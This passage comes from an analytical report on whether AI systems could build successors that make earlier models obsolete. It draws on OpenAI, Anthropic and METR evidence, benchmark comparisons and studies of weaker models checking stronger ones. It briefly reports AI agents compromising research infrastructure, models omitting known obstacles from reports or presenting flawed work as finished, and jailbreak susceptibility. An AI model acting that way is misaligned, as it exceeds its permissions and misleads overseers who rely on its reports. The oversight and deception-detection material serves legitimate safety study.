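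Ord expects the equation to stop matching reality before the point where it predicts infinite ability, but it may describe a large part of the growth first. He is more concerned that the equation treats improvement as continuous, although machines improve in steps. He compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

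The generation time, or the length of one step in the chain, may be months or years for AI, which is long enough to change the conclusion. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a chain can complete only finitely many generations before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount of ability, so the total gained by that date is finite, however large the individual gains are.

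### When ability goes to infinity

Ord proves that ability goes to infinity in a finite time exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations are completed before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. Ability also stays below some limit, even after infinitely many generations, if the gains have a finite total.

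In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which AIs take over the work of improving the computers they run on. Computing speeds were doubling regularly, and with AIs doing the work, each doubling would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many would fit into four years, as in Chalmers's example of a machine that designs ever faster successors.

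The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds need not double each time for the total time to be finite. Suppose the first generation takes two years, and a generation twice as fast takes half as long. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth is ten times as fast, the total has no limit, though it grows slowly. A thousand generations would take about 15 years and a million about 29 years.

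Ord gives two contrasting cases to show that generation times matter more than the size of the gains. The table shows both for chains that begin with an ability of 1 and a generation time of one year.

| | Chain with huge gains | Chain with tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by generation n | 1/n years | 1/n^1.01 years |
| Change in ability | Multiplied by 2^A | Increased by 1/n |
| Ability after four generations (about two years) | A number with 620 digits | About 3 |
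| Time taken by infinitely many generations | No limit | About 100.6 years |
| Does ability go to infinity at some date? | No | Yes |

The chain with tiny gains reaches an ability of only about 70 after 50 years and 517 after 100 years, but then passes every finite level within the next seven months. The chain with huge gains has finite ability on every date, although after two years it far exceeds anything the other chain reaches in a century.

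This distinction matters much less for obsolescence than for the mathematics. In the chain with huge gains, every machine is soon far behind, at least on this measure. In the chain with tiny gains, the thousandth machine is only about 0.01% better than its builder. Few users would bother to replace the builder for that, even though the chain's growth is infinite. An explosion can therefore consist of improvements that are hardly noticeable individually.

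We cannot tell from measured rates of progress which kind of chain we are in, because both conditions concern the whole sequence, and any finite run of generation times could continue either way. In Ord's example, an ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, ability would still be finite at every date.

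### How long each machine leads

A machine leads its chain from when it is finished until its successor is. If the generation time halves with every generation, each machine leads for half as long as the one before. The table compares Solomonoff's schedule with a version in which no generation can take less than three months.

| Machine | Lead with no minimum | Lead with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
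| First | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1 year | 1 year |
| Third | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth | 6.5 weeks | 3 months |
| Tenth | 34 hours | 3 months |
| Twentieth | 2 minutes | 3 months |

With no minimum, the first machine and all its successors lose their lead within four years. With the three-month minimum, the first machine has only five successors after four years and 29 after ten.

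Very short leads would make most machines irrelevant to ordinary users. Suppose a company needs a month to test a new machine and move its work over. With no minimum lead, it could use the fifth machine for about two weeks before a better one appeared. The seventh would already exist by the time it had installed the sixth, so the company would do better to skip most generations.

A machine can lose the lead without becoming obsolete. Suppose a new machine appears every three months, and a user switches only to one that is at least twice as good as the current one. If each generation is 50% better than the last, the user switches after two generations, or six months. If each is 1% better, the user switches after 70 generations, or 17.5 years. Each machine leads for three months in both cases, but the user's machine stays in use 35 times as long in the second.

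Ord calculates the doubling time by dividing the generation time by log₂(new ability/old ability). With a generation time of three months, the doubling time is about five months for gains of 50% and about 17 years for gains of 1%. Ord warns that one cannot tell from the doubling time whether ability will go to infinity, because the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. But the doubling time is often a better guide to how long a user will keep a machine, as long as the measure of ability reflects the user's task.

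Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, improving a model's pre-training takes months, and changing the software around a model may take seconds. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects the gains from them to run out if nothing else changes. Because of these differences, a system's software might be out of date within days while its chips are still among the best available.

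He suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. At first people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. AI systems then take over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off, which is known as saturation.

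A machine's lead would shorten while AI systems took over the research, then stay about the same length. Near the ceiling, successors might keep arriving at the same rate but improve by less and less, or each might take longer to find. If nobody could find a better design, the last machine would keep its lead.

Suppose the ceiling is 100 and growth follows a standard S-shaped curve. When ability reaches 50, the percentage growth rate is half what it would be without a ceiling. At 90 it is a tenth, and at 99 a hundredth. A user who upgrades only when a new machine is twice as good would never upgrade from one whose ability was above 50, although they might still switch to a cheaper one.

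The ceiling may apply to only one kind of machine. Ord mentions limits specific to silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, any of which could be far below the limits of intelligence. If so, the last machine in a stalled chain would avoid obsolescence only until someone found a different kind of machine to build.

Machines can also become obsolete much sooner without any change in the shape of the growth curve. Ord considers a case in which AI only makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of progress. A model that would have become obsolete in five years would then become obsolete in six months, if its users could switch that quickly.

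### Growth on a narrow measure

All these conclusions depend on what A measures. Ord warns that a narrow measure can go to infinity while important abilities are still missing. One of his examples is the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. Suppose one machine makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, its successor one in every 1,000, and the next one in every 10,000. The time between mistakes grows tenfold with each generation, but the share of tasks without a mistake rises only from 99% to 99.9% and then 99.99%. If the time between mistakes went to infinity, that share would reach 100%, and successors would stop improving on the quality of the work.

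Ord applies the same warning to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. It might still lack creativity or be poor at learning from experience or from a few examples. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, so even unlimited computing power might not help much with work that is hard to score automatically. Fast growth in A therefore does not establish premise 4, because a chain could improve enormously at programming but make little progress at tasks such as giving tactful advice.

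## Evidence on whether AI systems can build their successors

According to premise 2, any machine that surpasses its builders at the design task builds a machine that is even better at it. Nobody can test this directly yet, because no model has surpassed the company that built it at designing AI. But researchers can measure how much of the design task models already do, and whether AI improves faster as models do more of it.

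AI might help build the next model while people do most of the work, do most of the work itself under human direction, or do all of it, with gains that grow with each new model. There is strong evidence that AI helps. Whether it does most of the work depends on whether we measure work by hours and code or by ideas and decisions. Nobody has shown a leading model building a better successor on its own, and the recent speed-up has not lasted long enough to show whether the gains will keep growing. Premise 2 requires machines that can do this work without people, but it does not require the gains to grow.

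### Tests on parts of AI research

METR usually reports the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, called its time horizon. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a task that takes an expert 27 hours much sooner, but it fails at such tasks about half the time.

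Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually do at least as well as the skilled people METR tested.

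The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, works best when a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm.

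Designing evaluations is part of designing a model, because a builder needs to be able to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. A model that can't design evaluations could still build successors that score higher on tests people wrote. Once its successors got everything right, someone would have to write harder tests.

### OpenAI's account of its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that, by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Before June, agents were still working fewer hours in total than humans. The company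 aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Agents already do most of the work by this count of hours, but an hour of an agent's time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's. High-level planning was only a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to train a model at larger scale. People also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

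In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers give the agents.

The rates also vary greatly by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

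| Task | Share agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Building a successor involves all of these tasks. An agent that had to launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to run the finished model would complete all three without help only about 7% of the time, if its successes were independent. If its success rate at each task rose to 90%, it would complete all three 73% of the time. Full automation could therefore look remote for a long time and then arrive quickly. In practice, though, an agent can try again, and people can step in where it fails.

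OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on work that would take a person two to four hours, while METR's 50% horizon is as long as 27 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

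Naam is probably right that a long horizon on METR's tasks does not carry over directly to real research, which is messier than a test with checkable answers. But the two measures differ in other ways. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and it could only estimate how long the work would have taken a person. If researchers hand over vaguer or harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will also understate the improvement.

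OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, although models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea had been their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

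The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are the recollections of a few staff members, and it is often hard to say who had an idea first in a long conversation. But a model that contributes a central idea to its successor is doing part of the design task that the same group had credited entirely to people two months earlier.

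People at OpenAI can also stop the work. After finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down part of its training systems on July 20, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The agents' contribution to the next model depended on people deciding to resume the work.

### Anthropic's account

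Anthropic rates its research on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, which would require AI to find a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it without people.

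Someone who counts AL3 as AI doing most of the work could conclude that AI already does most of the work at Anthropic, although it is in charge of about a quarter of it. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with their own data and have a third party check it. For now, the index is a prototype that Anthropic built from its own Slack messages and other internal records.

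Other measures of activity have risen too. According to BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?*, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day by May 2026 as in 2024. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. These figures don't measure how much faster the models were improving.

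### Whether progress has sped up

METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency improvements, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people.

They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The blogger thezvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all their evidence, the researchers estimated a speed-up of about two times, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

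According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase and everything else for about 0.2, so progress without AI would have been roughly 20% faster than before. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

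Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

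In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani give further reasons for caution. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger than they were.

Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that recent training has not focused on, though it had too little earlier data on that test to be sure. So even if AI is speeding up its own development, the models may be improving much faster at some tasks than at others, and premise 4 requires them to improve at all tasks.

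The change appears smaller in OpenAI's figures. On its internal version of the same index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two speed-ups are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's estimate includes part of the recent period, whereas METR compared Anthropic's last year with the time before it.

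METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI substantially speeds up AI development. But people still direct the research, and Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working independently. METR saw some signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more.

The finding also doesn't establish that the gains will keep growing. If they do, the pace might be four times the old rate in a year and eight times a year later. If better tools have produced a one-time improvement, the pace will stay at about twice the old rate. A single year at the faster pace is consistent with both. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included the newest internal models, which fits a pace that is still rising, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

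The intervals between new models may be getting short. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. These dates are only a month or two apart, but the generation time may be longer, since work on each model probably began before the previous one was finished.

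Anthropic and METR disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not believe they had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

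### Whether limited computing power would stall the chain

Researchers test ideas by training models and running experiments on them, which takes chips as well as people. Even if AI agents could do the thinking and programming almost instantly, they might still have to wait for the experiments.

Staff surveys at Anthropic may be a sign that AI increases staff productivity more than it speeds up research. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Staff may have overestimated their productivity, but even if their estimates were accurate, the pace of research could have increased by much less.

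Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. People spend six weeks planning the experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results, and the experiments take four weeks to run on the chips. If AI makes the people's part 12 times as fast, the project takes four and a half weeks, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if their part took no time at all, the project would be only two and a half times as fast, because the experiments would still take four weeks to run.

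OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Its records from August illustrate how scarce chips are. After early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, evidently because they had other experiments waiting.

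OpenAI's researchers also seem to regard computing power as scarcer than colleagues. In a survey of 101 staff, OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If respondents valued the agents equally in both questions, they consider losing 30% of the computing power about as bad as losing 40% of the staff. The answers are hypothetical, but the respondents know what their teams would lose.

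Agents also need chips to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and one in ten used $23,000 worth or more. Unlike additional human researchers, additional AI researchers may therefore compete with their own experiments for computing power, much as Old and New competed when they shared chips.

The best evidence on the other side is that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

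Better algorithms could relieve the shortage of chips by reducing the computation that experiments need. If they halved the computation in the example, the sped-up project would take two and a half weeks, four times as fast as the original. Defenders of an intelligence explosion make this argument against the claim that experiments will remain a fixed bottleneck.

But researchers usually find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips, so progress that comes mostly from algorithms can still depend on chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether it does, because a company can use more computing power for experiments without using more to train its main models.

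A bottleneck can also be hard to see until AI has sped up everything else. In the example, the chips take 40% of the project's time at first but 89% once the people's part goes 12 times as fast. METR's forecast of 12 months without a serious bottleneck is therefore reassuring about the next few models, but weak evidence about a long chain of successors.

A chip shortage alone would probably not end the chain, but it would slow it to the rate at which companies could add chips and reduce the computing power each experiment needs. The slowdown could prevent an intelligence explosion without making premise 2 false.

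### What researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, conducted before coding agents were widely used. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents were divided on whether this argument was broadly correct.

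In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), METR considered the effects of automating AI research. METR thought that, if recent trends held, agents might match human researchers at difficult, months-long projects in under a decade, but noted that people still disagreed significantly. Toner, Beers and colleagues described a similar division in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on an expert workshop. Some observers see the growing use of AI in leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

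In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude, mainly tedious tasks. A year later, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Anthropic's index. The two figures measure different things, because engineers supervise the work that Claude leads rather than fully delegating it.

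Staff estimates are not very reliable, even though staff know the work better than outsiders do. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The same caution applies to the claim of twelvefold productivity, which came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

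Most of the OpenAI researchers whose views the company reported thought people were still better than AI systems at choosing research directions and judging the quality of results. But one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for long. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents can present work as finished when it contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

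The surveys of AI researchers cover whether AI will speed up its own development, and the staff surveys cover how useful today's models are, but none of these covers whether each generation of models will make the previous one obsolete. OpenAI came closest when it asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather work with the newest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. All but one chose the newest model. These researchers valued two years of progress more than an additional colleague, but the question didn't cover what each option would cost or whether the 2024 model would still be good enough for simpler work.

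## Tests of earlier and later models on the same tasks

Premise 4 of the obsolescence argument is that a machine that beats another at the design task also beats it at every other task. One task at which an older model still beats its successor would refute this premise. To find one, researchers need to give both models the same tasks under the same conditions, with enough tasks that luck cannot explain the difference.

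OpenAI's recent models are a fair test of premise 4 because the newest is also the most capable at design. According to OpenAI's system card, which describes the models' tests and risks and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on the blog thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. If premise 4 were true, we would expect Astra to beat earlier models at everything.

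### Where newer OpenAI models did better and worse

The largest improvement was in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and was faster and cheaper than its predecessor, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168.

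Gains in office work were smaller. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own comparisons, in which the new models scored five or six percentage points higher than the ones they replaced. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of that model's system card, found no large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in biology, although the models tend to refuse dangerous requests, which can lower their scores. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then did slightly worse on some biology tests and slightly better on the most demanding ones.

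The system card also lists things that got worse. The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and at first they were easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into breaking their safety rules. *AI #147* notes that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, ranked below GPT-5.1 in LMArena's Text Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Task | Older model | Newer model | How the newer model did |
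|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a simulated network | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every finished run; the older model never did |
| Breaking into the same network | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded every time, faster and at lower cost |
| Professional assignments with several steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.2 points higher, at under a third of the cost |
| Projects in consulting, finance and design | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 6.2 points higher |
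| The same kinds of project | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 5.3 points higher |
| Biology tests for OpenAI's High risk level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Slightly lower |
| Reporting known obstacles | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Worse |
| Resisting jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Worse, then partly corrected |
| Winning votes in the Text Arena | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ranked lower |

The newer model is better in five of the nine rows, but this is not an estimate of how often newer models are better. OpenAI chose which results to put in its launch announcement, and its system card covers risks, where the company has reason to report setbacks.

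Most of the setbacks concern honesty, caution and style, which developers shape in post-training, so they may be easy to reverse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative because the model often misjudged what the user wanted, although it solved extremely hard problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the previous model, had described that model as better than earlier ones at making the right call when instructions are open to interpretation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would make its next models nicer to work with.

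If OpenAI and the users are both right, the skill improved in one generation and declined in the next, while design ability kept rising. Chalmers allowed for this pattern by assuming only a loose link between abilities. It would refute premise 4 as stated, but the weaker claim that some later model will surpass each earlier one could still be true.

On some tests, a successor has almost no room to score higher. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

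### Choosing between safety proposals

Judging research proposals is part of the design task, since a builder that pursues poor ideas wastes computing power. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 read research proposals written by people and inferred what questions might have prompted them. It then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

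Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers who had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion agreed with the first researcher's preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, matched that preference 60% of the time. The other models scored between 41% and 59%, and random guessing would score about 50%.

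The test included five successive Claude Opus models. In the main version of the test, a model had to predict the score of a particular researcher. In another version, it gave its own opinion.

| Model | Released | Predicting a researcher's preference | Giving its own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% | 46% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% | 47% |
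| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% | 55% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% | 62% |

The newest model did slightly worse than the oldest on the main version of the task, but 16 points better when the models gave their own opinions. Either result alone could mislead readers about whether newer models are better at this task.

Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But on the main version, the two models scored 51% and 48%, close to chance.

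### How much 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. If 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Its score rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

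Differences between two models are even less certain. If their mistakes are unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so most changes from one Opus model to the next could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real six-point difference would take roughly a thousand pairs.

The pairs also overlap, since they contain only 50 different proposals. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test and one of the smallest, did better than Opus 5 on the main version. Its score dropped noticeably when Baig and colleagues removed the proposals that appeared most often. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the preferences that counted as correct.

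The gap between the experts and Fable 5 is larger, but they worked under different conditions. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. One of the test's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

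Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Baig and colleagues told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. This kind of bias can push scores below chance, which may partly explain why several models scored under 50%, though a score only slightly below 50% could also be bad luck.

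The way the proposals were made may also have contributed. Opus 4.6 had already graded many drafts and kept the best, so the remaining weaknesses were probably ones models like it tend to miss. A test on proposals written by people might give higher scores.

A much larger test points to a similar weakness in producing ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Human experts, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper. This makes it less likely that the models had seen opportunities that people missed.

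### Checking a proof without being able to find it

An older model that can no longer compete at a task might still be able to check the work of models that can, because checking is often easier than producing. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Mathematical proofs can have the same property. Mowshowitz notes the announcement of a Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. That program, called the kernel, is small and applies a fixed set of rules, rejecting the proof if any step breaks one. It needs no information about how the proof was found, and the time it takes depends on the proof's length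 and the calculations in it, not on how much insight the proof required.

The proof-checking kernel cannot design anything, and Claude surpasses it at almost every task. But it can check Claude's proofs, and it could check those of a far more capable successor just as reliably. It is the clearest example of a machine that can remain useful however capable the machines it checks become.

However, the kernel only confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. Someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Most work also has no exact statement to check. For example, nobody can write in Lean what it means for a new model to be wise or for a research proposal to be promising.

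Part of the kernel's advantage may carry over to less formal work. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts individual facts from a record of an AI agent's behaviour, and a logic program then determines whether they amount to deception. With a 7-billion-parameter model extracting the facts, the system was more than 90% accurate even on agents ten times that size, while ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents got larger. But the small model still has to extract the facts correctly, which may be harder if an agent is good at hiding them.

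### When the checker is a language model

A language model checking an answer has no fixed rules to apply. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and check each other's solutions. The checkers usually recognised correct solutions but were much worse at rejecting wrong ones from strong models. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

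When weak models get a problem wrong, they tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Suppose the weaker solver gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong. At the rejection rates for Qwen2.5-72B, the checker would miss about 16 of the weaker solver's errors and about 17 of the stronger solver's. The user would therefore end up with about as many undetected errors from the stronger solver, even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

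Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When checkers wrongly rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39% of the cases involved a mistake in the checker's own working. Checking this way loses much of its advantage over solving, because it requires the ability that the older model lacks.

When the solver was strong or the problems were very hard, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters, because neither helped much. Checking helped weaker solvers most. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's checking reduced the gap between an older-style small model, Gemma2-9B, and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. A weaker model can stay competitive if a better model checks its work.

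### How large a gap a checker can manage

One way to extend a weak checker's reach is a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated how often this would succeed if the strongest model were 400 Elo points ahead of the trusted one, which usually means odds of about ten to one in the stronger model's favor. The estimates were 52% for a debate, 14% for the party game Mafia, 10% for finding a hidden flaw in computer code and 9% for a war game. They were lower still for stronger models. If each generation gained 100 points, a model would be 400 points behind the newest one after four generations.

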